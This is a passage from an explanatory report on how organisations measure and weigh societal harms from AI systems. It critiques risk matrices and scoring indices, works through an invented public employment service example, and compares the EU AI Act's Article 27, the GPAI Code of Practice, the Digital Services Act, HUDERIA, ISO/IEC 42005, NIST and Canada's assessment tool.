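Likelihood is ambiguous too. Suppose one in 10,000 of the assistant's answers wrongly leads someone to lose their benefits, and it gives a million answers a year (invented figures). The chance of this harm is 0.01% for a given answer, which rates a 1, but practically 100% over the year, which rates a 5. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns that companies assessing their own systems could choose whichever interpretation suits them, which it calls "risk hacking". A company might even benefit from collecting less data, because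 a harm that nobody has recorded can appear to have a probability of zero. The paper recommends asking for estimates under several interpretations.

Multiplying severity by likelihood can also make a rare catastrophe look minor, even when both are real quantities. One alternative, which Gasiola and colleagues call "severity-first", is to judge severity on its own and estimate likelihood only for harms above a chosen level of severity.

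### How human-rights assessors judge severity

Human-rights assessors also put severity first, and they judge it by the three criteria in the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. *Human Rights Impact Assessment Guidance and Toolbox* (Götzmann, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) defines scale as the seriousness of the impact, scope as the number of people affected, and irremediability as any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least equivalent to their situation before the impact. An assessment of the invented employment service might look like this.

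| Harm | Scale | Scope | Can the service put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older jobseekers lose interviews | Serious for those who stay unemployed | 30,000 people | It can correct the ranking but can't give back years of work |
| Letters become uniform | Slight for most people | Most of the 200,000 users | Yes, while people still remember their own style |
| Wrong advice costs people their benefits | Very serious for anyone who can't pay the rent | About 100 people a year | It can pay the money back but may not be able to reverse an eviction |

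An impact can be severe on one criterion alone, so the wrong advice could come first even though it affects the fewest people. An organisation still has to deal with all the harms, but severity determines the order. Likelihood matters later, when the organisation schedules the remedies. Some newer methods for assessing AI systems, including the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, consider likelihood alongside the three criteria.

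Assessors also consider who is affected. Götzmann and colleagues point out that the death of one animal is far worse for a family with no other income than for a farmer with a hundred animals. They also describe ten impacts that each affect five people out of 100. Each impact looks small, but if the same five people suffer all ten, the cause may be systematic discrimination. Minor impacts from several companies can also add up to a severe one, even if each company stays within its legal limits.

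The three criteria don't determine which of two harms is worse when one is more serious and the other affects more people. Götzmann and colleagues leave this to professional judgement and dialogue with the people affected, and say there is no universal threshold for a severe impact. This makes the judgement visible, but two careful teams could rank the same harms differently.

### AI Harmonics

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) tried to make such rankings more systematic by using records of past incidents. Their data came from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI. In March and April 2024, invited experts recorded which groups each incident harmed and how, producing 816 annotations in nine categories of harm.

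The team then ranked nine groups by how severe it considered harm to each: artists (1), subjects (2), businesses (3), investors (4), workers (5), users (6), vulnerable groups (7), government (8) and the general public (9). "Subjects" are people, such as patients or students, whom a system targets and who have little control over it. The team presents this order as an example, which users of the method can replace.

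For each category of harm, the team calculated what share of the annotations concerned each group. It summarised these shares with two measures, the criticality index, which comes from research on cyber risk, and a new metric called AIH. The team defines AIH as the area under a curve, but with nine groups both measures depend only on r, the average rank of the groups harmed:

Criticality index = (r − 1) ÷ 8

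AIH = (r − 0.5) ÷ 9

If four of a category's ten annotations concerned workers and six concerned the general public, r would be (4 × 5 + 6 × 9) ÷ 10 = 7.4. The criticality index would be 0.80 and AIH about 0.77.

Political and economic harms had the highest AIH, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73. Financial and business harms had the lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need urgent attention.

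This conclusion depends heavily on how the team ranked the groups. A category scores highly if it mostly harms the general public and government, which the team placed at the top. Swapping up to five random pairs of neighbouring groups in the ranking barely changed the order of the categories. But across all possible rankings of the groups, the AIH of political and economic harms ranges from 0.13 to 0.86. Many people would also object to ranking harm to the general public, which includes passers-by, above harm to vulnerable groups, which include children and disabled people.

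Averaging the ranks also repeats the problem with risk matrices by treating every step between neighbouring groups as equal. If one category harms artists and the general public equally often and another harms only workers, both would have an average rank of 5 and an AIH of 0.5. The metric therefore can't show whether harm is concentrated on one group, although Vei and colleagues describe it as a measure of concentration.

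The choice of index can reverse which types of harm rank highest and lowest. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), a follow-up that includes two members of the team, used 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of each incident from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm. For direct harm, malicious content had the highest AIH and environmental harm the lowest. A new index, which measures how much the ratings cluster at the same levels, ranked environmental harm first and malicious content last.

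Environmental harm ranked first because almost all its ratings were 1, the lowest level above zero. Its score was 0.461, and it would have been 0.462 if every rating had been 1. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't in itself mean that a harm is more severe or more common. That makes the index a poor basis for setting priorities, although they suggest it can help with this.

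Rankings built on incident records also tend to miss slow harms, because the databases do. Only 24 of the 1,498 incidents belong to the tracker's socioeconomic and environmental domain. AIH uses shares, so having few incidents doesn't lower a category's score, but the shares describe only reported cases. Incident records can help assessors compare sudden harms, but for slow ones they need repeated surveys or employment records.

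### Weighted scoring

To choose between designs, assessors have to consider several harms together. In weighted scoring, they score each harm, multiply each score by its weight, add up the results and choose the design with the lowest total. Here the employment service compares two designs for its assistant, using invented scores from 0 (no harm) to 10 (the worst harm considered).

| | Trust | Culture | Distribution | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 |
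|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design X | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3.67 | 4.3 |
| Design Y | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.00 | 3.9 |

Design X is better with equal weights, but design Y is better if trust gets half the weight. A service that published only one of these totals would hide the judgement that decided the result. It should publish the range of weights under which each design is better.

If t, c and d are the weights for trust, culture and distribution, then:

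Total for X − total for Y = 3t − c − 3d

Y wins when this difference is above zero. The weights add up to 1, so replacing d with 1 − t − c simplifies the condition to t > 0.5 − c ÷ 3.

| Weight on culture | Y wins if the weight on trust is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 |

If culture's weight is above 0.75, X always wins. X wins with 62.5% of possible combinations of weights, but that percentage isn't the probability that X is better, since few people would give culture a weight of 0.9.

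The service could ask jobseekers, caseworkers and employers for their own weights and mark them on this range. If every group's weights favoured the same design, the groups wouldn't need to agree on the weights. The groups are likely to differ, though. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) found that people's ratings of harm from AI vary systematically with traits such as education.

The scores need testing as well. If X's trust score were 5 instead of 6, X would be the better option under both sets of weights, scoring 3.8 against 3.9 in the second case. The service also needs to define what a point represents. Suppose each trust point represents a drop of one percentage point in the share of people who trust the service, and each distribution point represents 1,000 lost interviews. Equal weights would then make a drop of one percentage point in trust equivalent to 1,000 lost interviews,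 and jobseekers can debate whether that is right without knowing algebra.

Adding scores lets a low score for one harm offset a high score for another. With equal weights, a design that scores 9, 0 and 0 gets the same total as one that scores 3, 3 and 3. Someone who thinks the worst harm matters most could compare only each design's highest score, but designs X and Y would then tie because each has a highest score of 6.

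The weights in a harm assessment should reflect how much each harm ought to count, so historical data can't supply them. Krisper describes a weighted score that Austria's public employment service introduced in 2018 to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Its designers derived the weights from past data, so the weights reflected how employers had treated people, and women got lower scores than men.

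### How much evidence is enough

Assessors must also decide when the evidence of a harm is strong enough to act on. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't make such decisions without a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer should depend on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should be more certain that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

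Suppose stopping a harmless ranking would cost the employment service €1 million, and keeping a harmful one would cost jobseekers €9 million (invented figures). If p is the probability that the ranking is harmful, the expected costs of keeping and stopping it are equal when 9p = 1 − p, or p = 10%. The service should therefore stop the ranking if p is above 10%. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold would be 50%, and a 30% probability of harm would no longer justify stopping the ranking.

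Statistical conventions also allow a higher risk of missing a real effect (20% in the previous section's sample-size calculation) than of raising a false alarm (5%). For an irreversible harm, it may be better to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real effects.

Underestimating and overestimating how well a model predicts can both cause harm. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a scientific contest to predict how people's lives turn out. If researchers wrongly conclude that such predictions are poor, governments may miss a chance to target help more effectively. If they wrongly conclude that the predictions are good, governments may adopt algorithms that harm the people they are supposed to help.

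The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. On this view, the service's researchers would report a 30% probability that the ranking is harmful, and a minister would decide what to do. An advantage is that someone accountable to the public makes the value judgement.

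Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report a probability of 30%, a scientist must first accept, on imperfect evidence, that 30% is the right figure. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that value judgements also enter earlier in a study. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, for example, experts examining the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours makes dioxins look more dangerous. Similarly, the employment service's researchers have to decide how to count jobseekers who aren't sure whether the assistant's advice was wrong.

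Jeffrey's proposal is still good, because people who disagree about how bad different mistakes would be can use the same probability. But Rudner and Douglas are right that the probability involves value judgements. The researchers should therefore calculate it twice, counting the unclear answers one way and then the other, and publish both results.

### Harms that resist a common scale

Weighted scores and expected costs both work only if different harms can be measured on one scale. That scale is usually money, which Gasiola and colleagues observe suits property better than freedom of expression or democracy. Courts sometimes award money for breaches of rights, but the amount doesn't show what someone would have sold the right for. For example, an EU court awarded a man €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data to another country, which doesn't mean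 he would have accepted €400 for the right.

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for values that have no common measure. Suppose someone thinks losing a regional style of writing is neither better nor worse than losing 500 interviews. If the two losses were equal, losing 510 interviews would be worse than losing the style. If that person still can't say which is worse, the two losses weren't equal, and no exchange rate between them will capture the person's view.

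An assessor can still compare some designs without a common scale. If one design does less harm than another in at least one respect and no more in any other, it is better whatever weights the harms are given. Neither X nor Y is better than the other in this way, so the service would have to publish each design's three scores separately, choose a design and explain the choice.

### Limits and benefits

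Some harms may be so serious that no benefit can justify them. Gasiola and colleagues argue that when a system interferes with the core of a fundamental right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose. Before scoring, an assessor can reject every design that would cause such a harm, then compare only the rest.

Where the limit is set can decide the outcome. If the service allowed no score above 5 for distribution, it would have to reject Y, however much people cared about trust. The same limit on trust would rule out X. Strict limits are also hard to apply because almost any system has some small chance of breaking one. Gasiola and colleagues accept that a very low probability may justify strict rules instead of a ban. A workable limit therefore has to specify both a harm and a probability.

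It is less clear whether benefits can compensate for harms below the limit. Götzmann and colleagues say the Guiding Principles don't allow a company to offset harm to human rights with good deeds elsewhere. They warn that a company may advertise the jobs it creates to distract from the harm it causes. Gasiola and colleagues, by contrast, interpret the EU's AI Act as weighing harms against a system's purpose.

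Whether a system's benefits justify its harms depends largely on who gets the benefits. A jobseeker can decide for herself whether to accept a bland letter in return for a better chance of an interview. An older jobseeker whom the ranking keeps out of work gains nothing when someone younger finds a job sooner. The service should therefore report benefits and harms separately for each group. If it keeps a system that benefits one group and harms another, it should justify the decision to the people harmed and offer them a remedy, such as extra time with a caseworker.

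### Who may set a threshold

Only about a quarter of the measures Rismani and colleagues reviewed had a stated criterion for interpreting the result, so somebody usually has to set one. Developers know best what a system can achieve, but they have a financial reason to choose a threshold it already meets. Independent experts can estimate what would happen at each threshold, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how many lost interviews are acceptable. Affected people have the strongest claim to be heard, though their interests can conflict, as those of younger and older jobseekers do here.

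For a public employment service, the threshold should probably be set by a minister or elected body that can change or stop the system and has to answer for the decision. Developers and experts would supply estimates, and jobseekers would help to draft the threshold and could challenge it. The minister should publish the threshold before anyone sees the results, and state what quantity it applies to, what period it covers and what the service must do if the system crosses it. For example, the service might have to suspend the ranking if the best estimate were that it had lost jobseekers over 55 more than 1,000 interviews in a year. If the estimate were 1,100, the minister could still raise the limit to 1,200, but would have to defend the change in public.

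## What laws and standards require

Most laws and standards on AI require or advise an organisation to assess its system's effects, but let the organisation decide how much harm is acceptable. Existing law sets no limit on lost interviews that a minister could copy.

Seven frameworks cover societal effects in some form. Three come from the EU: Article 27 of the AI Act, the Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models, and Article 34 of the Digital Services Act. The fourth is the Canadian federal government's scoring tool. The other three are guidance that any organisation can use: the Council of Europe's HUDERIA, the international standard ISO/IEC 42005, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

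| Framework | Who assesses | Societal harms that count | Evidence | Who is consulted | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Effects on people's fundamental rights | Written descriptions | Nobody has to be | A regulator; for public authorities, the public sees a summary |
| Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models | Four specified risks, plus others the developer identifies | Tests of the model and wider research | Outside evaluators in many cases | The EU's AI Office; sometimes the public sees a summary |
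| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | Effects on rights, elections, public debate, health and more | The platform's own analysis and a yearly outside audit | Affected groups and experts, where appropriate | Regulators; the public sees an edited version |
| HUDERIA | Governments and companies that adopt it | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Analysis of the context and ratings of each risk | Affected people | Whoever adopts it decides |
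| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation | Effects on individuals, groups and societies | The organisation chooses | Interested parties | The organisation decides |
| NIST framework | Any organisation | Harm to people, communities, society and the environment | Measurements, and a record of what nobody can measure | Users and affected communities | The organisation decides |
| Canada's tool | Federal departments | Rights, health, economic interests and the environment | A scored questionnaire | Consultation earns points | The public |

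### Article 27, item by item

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from certain deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work. The duty covers only public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The Act classes systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk, so the invented employment service would have to assess its ranking, but a private company that ranked its own applicants with the same software would not. According to Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), the European Parliament had proposed a duty for nearly all high-risk systems, but the other EU lawmakers pressed for a narrower one.

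The assessment has six items, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* sets out in full. The answers below are invented.

| Item | What the deployer must describe | The employment service's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The processes in which it will use the system | The assistant ranks jobseekers for each vacancy, and a caseworker sends the list to the employer |
| (b) | How long and how often it will use the system | Every working day for three years |
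| (c) | The people and groups likely to be affected | Jobseekers, especially those over 55, and rival applicants outside the service |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm to those people and groups | Older jobseekers lose interviews |
| (e) | How people will oversee the system | A caseworker can change the order before sending the list |
| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including how it handles complaints | It suspends the ranking, and a named manager answers complaints within two weeks |

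Item (c) is broad enough to include people who never use the service. Item (d) is the only one about harm, and it doesn't require a measurement. The service could write that older jobseekers "may receive fewer interviews" without estimating how many. Mantelero argues that a purely descriptive assessment would defeat the law's purpose, because the deployer has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk. That reading is sensible, but an official filling in the six items in a hurry could easily miss it.

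Lawyers can also read item (f) in two ways. It might require the service to say what it will do once older jobseekers have lost interviews. Mantelero thinks a risk materialises earlier, when the deployer designs a use that could do harm, so the service would have to act before the launch. His reading fits a law meant to prevent harm. The reference to complaints suggests that plans for after the launch matter too, and a careful deployer would prepare for both stages.

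The deployer must finish the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's developer. It must update the information if it "considers" that something has changed, but there is no fixed date for a review. This is a serious weakness for slow harms, such as jobseekers losing interviews or employers growing tired of uniform letters, because they appear only after launch. If the deployer doesn't look for such changes, it will have no reason to update the information.

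### When the duty starts and who reads the result

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for most high-risk uses, including recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026) confirms that Article 27 applies from the later date. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint critique by digital rights groups, points to a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for public authorities, so some public bodies may have longer.

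The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, has published a draft of the template that deployers will have to fill in. The draft follows the six items, and the public can comment on it until 15 January 2027. The Commission plans to turn the final version into an online tool. Mantelero warned in 2024 that a questionnaire alone can't capture the context in which an organisation uses a system. Even with a form, somebody who knows local employers has to work out who might be harmed.

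The Omnibus also changed how the Article 27 assessment relates to the data protection impact assessment, which EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data. To avoid duplication, a deployer can now refer to or copy parts of the data protection assessment where they already meet an Article 27 obligation. EDRi fears that some deployers will claim the older document covers everything and skip the new assessment. The worry is reasonable, because data protection assessments rarely cover much beyond data. The employment service's data protection assessment might cover who can open a jobseeker's CV and how long the service keeps it, but not whether the ranking prevents her from getting interviews.

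After completing the assessment, the deployer sends the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through that regulator if they need them for their work. Public authorities must also enter a summary of their findings in an EU database that is mostly public. A jobseeker could therefore read that the service had identified a risk to older people but might not learn how it reached that conclusion.

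She also has no right to take part in the assessment. Under a recital, which explains the law but creates no duty, deployers "could involve" affected groups and independent experts. Parliament's version would have required deployers to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible, and given outside bodies six weeks to respond. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the final article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active participation. Even a strict duty would not settle who speaks for the people affected, since older jobseekers whom the ranking disadvantages may not know they have anything in common.

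Enforcement could also be weak. The Act sets no specific fine for breaking Article 27 and leaves penalties to each country, which can decide how far to fine public authorities. Some countries already exempt public bodies from fines under data protection law. If they did the same under the Act, many of the organisations covered by Article 27 would face no fine for ignoring it.

### Mantelero's model

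Article 27 doesn't explain how to judge the size of a risk, so Mantelero proposes a method. An assessor takes each right separately and rates the likelihood and severity of harm to it. Likelihood combines the probability of a bad outcome with exposure, the share of the potentially affected group that the outcome could reach. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort people would need to overcome and reverse it. Every rating is low, medium, high or very high, so an undecided assessor has no middle option to choose.

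With invented ratings, two of the employment service's results might look like this.

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Very high: probability high, exposure very high | High: gravity high, effort high | Very high |
| Data protection | Medium: probability low, exposure very high | Low: gravity low, effort low | Low |

The service may not average the two rows. In Mantelero's example, a credit-scoring system protects personal data well but discriminates, and the data protection doesn't make the discrimination acceptable. After choosing its safeguards, the service rates the risk to each right again to see whether it has fallen. A remaining high risk may be acceptable if the law requires the feature that causes it or if a competing right prevails, but the assessor considers such reasons only after rating the risk.

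This avoids the false arithmetic of the risk matrices described earlier, because there are no numbers to multiply, and it also protects small groups. If the assistant failed all 300 deaf jobseekers at the service (an invented number), exposure would be rated very high, even though they are a tiny share of the 200,000 total. The drawback is that a fault affecting all 30,000 jobseekers over 55 would get the same exposure rating, so the service should publish the number of people affected next to each rating.

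Combining the ratings also takes judgement. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a high probability and a low exposure make a medium or a high likelihood. Mantelero wants experts to design the grid for each case and record their reasons. He reports positive feedback from three expert meetings in Istanbul, Barcelona and Ankara, which suggests that specialists find the method usable. A better test would be to give several teams the same system and see whether they reach the same ratings.

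The approach is spreading anyway. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), a free desktop tool from Catalonia's data protection authority rates four risk indicators for every affected right. Mantelero also prepared a note, for the Commission's research department, advising scientists who apply for EU funding. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the note uses the same four levels and gives examples of effects on 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The note is not official EU guidance.

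### What a rights frame leaves out

People can go to court over rights, which is an advantage over most of the measures in earlier sections. Rights also cover more than privacy and discrimination. In its note for researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives the example of robots that keep children company at school. The values these robots suggest could affect freedom of thought and cultural, religious and linguistic diversity. An assessor can therefore raise harm to a culture in a fundamental rights impact assessment.

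The loss of variety in jobseekers' letters is much harder to rate. The assessor has to judge how seriously the system interferes with someone's rights, and uniform letters may not interfere with anyone's. Each jobseeker is free to rewrite the draft, and some of the people who might regret the loss haven't been born. An honest assessor would probably rate the risk as low for every individual.

A rights assessment can miss effects on trust and distribution in the same way. Nobody has a right to live in a country where people trust the employment service. If every employer in an occupation hires fewer beginners, young people lose opportunities, but there may be no discrimination for a court to find. An organisation that cares about these effects needs a second assessment alongside the rights assessment, with its own indicators and thresholds. Mantelero's note similarly pairs the rights assessment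 with an ethics review, which can consider the values of the communities where researchers use a system.

### The Code of Practice and its list of risks

Article 27 applies to organisations that use AI. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, and they can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risks", a legal term for large-scale risks from these models. The term is narrower than the systemic layer of evaluation described earlier.

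Developers who sign the chapter must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also consider a wider range of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power. A developer must fully assess one of these wider risks only if it concludes that the risk is systemic for its model.

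The first draft, from November 2024, was closer to this field's concerns. Its main list of risks included large-scale discrimination. It also included manipulation that threatens democratic values, with examples such as loss of trust in the media and more uniform knowledge. The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination and several other societal risks to a list that developers only had to consider.

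Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested to the Commission that a code written to apply the law was narrowing it, since the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole. They also warned that a widely used model could help someone interfere in an election or spread discrimination across many products at once.

The legal case for the drafters' shorter list comes from another part of the same definition, which limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A small, old model can discriminate against older applicants as easily as a new one, whereas helping an amateur build a weapon requires a highly capable model. Discrimination also depends heavily on how an employer or a bank uses the model, which its developer may not know.

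This argument is stronger for a single biased decision than for an effect on society. If hundreds of companies build their hiring tools on one model, a slight bias in that model reaches applicants at all of them, and only the developer can correct it for everyone. The final compromise keeps such risks under consideration but lets the developer, which has the most to lose, decide whether they are systemic.

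A developer's decision about whether a harm is a systemic risk also affects who has to work on it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must divide four tasks among its staff and governing bodies: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. The developer must give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. If it decides that harm to democracy isn't a systemic risk of its model, it doesn't have to give anyone those resources to study that harm.

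### Platform assessments under the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act has the broadest mandatory list. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks, they must assess four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
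- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm concerning gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental wellbeing

These companies can't exclude elections from their assessment. They must consider how severe and how probable each risk is, reduce the risks they find, and pay for an independent audit every year. They then publish the assessment and the audit, though they can remove confidential parts.

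The duty also covers some AI systems. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the Digital Omnibus directs regulators to look first at the platform's assessment. A recital gives the platforms' "potential to cause complex and large societal harms" as one reason. Regulators could therefore ask how a chatbot in a large social network affects elections, even though they would not ask this about an identical chatbot in a small company's app.

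Platforms published their first assessments in late 2024. In March 2025 a coalition of civil society groups reviewed them and complained that they focused on what users post and gave too little attention to platform design, such as recommendation systems. The coalition also found few figures that outsiders could use to check whether safeguards worked. These groups campaign for stricter rules, but regulators have made a similar complaint. In preliminary findings in July 2025, the Commission said that the shopping platform Temu had based its assessment on general industry information rather than details about its own marketplace.

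A broad list of harms doesn't guarantee good evidence. A platform can write a long chapter on elections without estimating how much its recommendations affect what voters believe. The previous sections describe ways to estimate this, such as randomised trials, but Article 34 doesn't require any particular method.

### Three sets of guidance

HUDERIA goes further than Article 27 by covering democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted the current method, which isn't legally binding, in November 2024. It has four parts: an analysis of the context, a process for involving the people affected, an assessment of the risks, and a plan to reduce them.

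A 2021 proposal by the Alan Turing Institute shows how a formula can distort such an assessment. It scored severity out of 6 and likelihood out of 4, then added the two, and Mantelero objects that nobody explained this ratio. Part of the severity score depended on how many people a system harmed, and the lowest band ran from 1 to 10,000 people. If a health service's system discriminated against all 5,000 of a country's patients with a rare disease, the harm would still fall in the lowest band.

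Mantelero also doubts that anyone can set a benchmark for the level of democracy or measure how one AI system changes it. A single democracy score would be hard to defend, but an assessor can measure narrower things, such as whether people recognise genuine news or how many know how to appeal against an official decision. If the method left democracy out altogether, nobody would have a reason to collect even those figures.

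ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is the most general of the three. It explains how an organisation can plan, carry out and record an assessment of an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and societies, including the effects of foreseeable misuse. It also recommends setting thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, but lets the organisation decide what they should be. Because it contains only recommendations, an organisation can't be certified against it, but it can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard that requires an impact assessment. A certificate can therefore show a buyer that the employment service has a process for assessing harm, but not that the harm is small.

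The NIST framework, published in January 2023, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation sets its rules and responsibilities, works out the context and possible effects, measures the risks and decides what to do about them. NIST considers benefits as well as harms and, like ISO, doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Its most useful idea for slow harms is that an organisation should document the risks it can't or won't measure. If the employment service recorded that it had no data on the style of application letters, readers would at least know not to take the lack of findings about culture as evidence of no effect.

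### How Canada's tool produces a level

Unlike the other frameworks, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment combines answers into a single result. Federal departments complete it for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The figures here are for the version Mantelero examined in early 2024 and may have changed since.

A department first answers questions about the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. One question is whether the department considered an alternative without automation. The answers add up to a risk score of at most 126 points. The department then answers questions about consultation and safeguards, which produce a mitigation score. The tool reduces the risk score by 15% only if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

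| Share of the maximum | Level |
|---|---|
| Up to 25% | I: little or no impact |
| 26–50% | II: moderate |
| 51–75% | III: high |
| 76–100% | IV: very high |

Suppose the employment service were Canadian and its assistant scored 70 of 126 risk points (an invented figure). That is about 56%, which puts the assistant at level III. It would stay there with a mitigation score of 79%, but a score of 80% would cut its risk points by 15%, to 59.5 (about 47%), and move it to level II. A person must make the final decision at level III, while at level II the system may decide by itself. Recording one more safeguard on the form could therefore allow the service to remove the caseworker from the decision. Mantelero found no evidence behind either the 80% threshold or the 15% reduction.

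The weights matter even more, because questions about effects on fundamental rights account for at most 20 of the 126 points, while questions about data account for 44. A system with the worst possible answers on rights and no other points would reach only 16% of the maximum and be rated level I. No real system would score like that, since the questions about the project and the data also touch on vulnerable people and privacy. But the example shows that a project can get a low total even when one answer ought to be enough to stop it.

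Canada's tool still has two advantages. The level it assigns triggers requirements that a department can't negotiate, such as outside review and human involvement. The department must also publish the completed assessment, so critics can look up the answers and dispute them. A fairly simple fix to the formula would be to keep the total but add a rule that a very high impact on any right leads to at least level III.

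### Whether assessments change decisions

Researchers have studied how organisations carry out assessments much more than whether the assessments change what the organisations do. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has studied how providers and deployers in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden assess high-risk AI. It interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and held interviews and focus groups with people whose rights are at stake. Interviews can show where assessors struggle, but they are less reliable for showing whether an assessment improved a system, because a manager who credits the assessment may have planned the improvement anyway.

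The clearest example of a changed decision comes from enforcement. In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok because it had launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing risks such as addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later agreed to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The duty to assess gave the Commission grounds to act before anyone had proved that the rewards harmed people. But TikTok changed its decision because of the threat of a penalty, so the case is a poor guide to what happens when an organisation assesses itself and no regulator objects.

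Researchers could learn more about what the assessment changes with a simple study. They would ask an organisation to record its plans beforehand, including the features it intends to launch and the safeguards it has already chosen, and then compare those plans with what it launches. For example, 20 employment services could take part, with a random half doing the assessment three months after the others (invented figures). Differences between the groups during those months would show what the assessment had changed. The AI Office has invited deployers to test its draft template on their own systems, and it could collect the first part of this evidence by asking each of them what they would have done without it.

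## What assessors need and how to carry out an assessment

A template lists questions, but an organisation still needs someone who knows how to answer them. None of the providers and deployers interviewed for FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had a structured way of checking for risks to fundamental rights. They mostly checked data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Nobody working on employment systems mentioned the right to engage in work, although these systems help to decide who gets a job. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the AI Act's duties for these systems applied, so practice may have improved since.

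### Why practitioners leave some harms unmeasured

Specialists also have trouble finding instruments they can use. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose job includes checking language model systems for harms such as stereotyping. Nine of them worked at large technology companies or AI start-ups. They knew of many public instruments, including StereoSet, but no more than two of them used any one instrument. Five had found none they could use.

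Participants cared most about an instrument's validity and its specificity, meaning how well it fits a particular system and setting. All 12 participants had rejected instruments that fell short on these. One examined a dataset for detecting gender bias and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Another needed tests for a workplace product, but the existing ones imitated casual chat. Half were uneasy about using any public test set, because the answers may have been in a model's training data.

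Participants only then considered whether they could interpret a score and act on it. Five of them often put off measuring a harm if they couldn't see a clear way to reduce it. This is understandable when a team has limited time, but it means societal harms may go unmeasured, because they seldom have an obvious fix within the product. If nobody measures how similar jobseekers' letters are because no engineer knows how to make them more varied, managers will have no reason to look for a remedy.

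The sample was small and hard to recruit. The team sent cold emails to 73 practitioners and got one interview, so the other participants came through personal contacts, social media and referrals. Some people declined because of confidentiality agreements, and those who had struggled with public instruments may have been more eager to talk. The interviews were all in English and took place in summer 2024. They are good evidence that these problems exist, but they don't establish how common they are. Participants did report similar trouble with other contested concepts, such as disinformation.

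### How far people have tested the available methods

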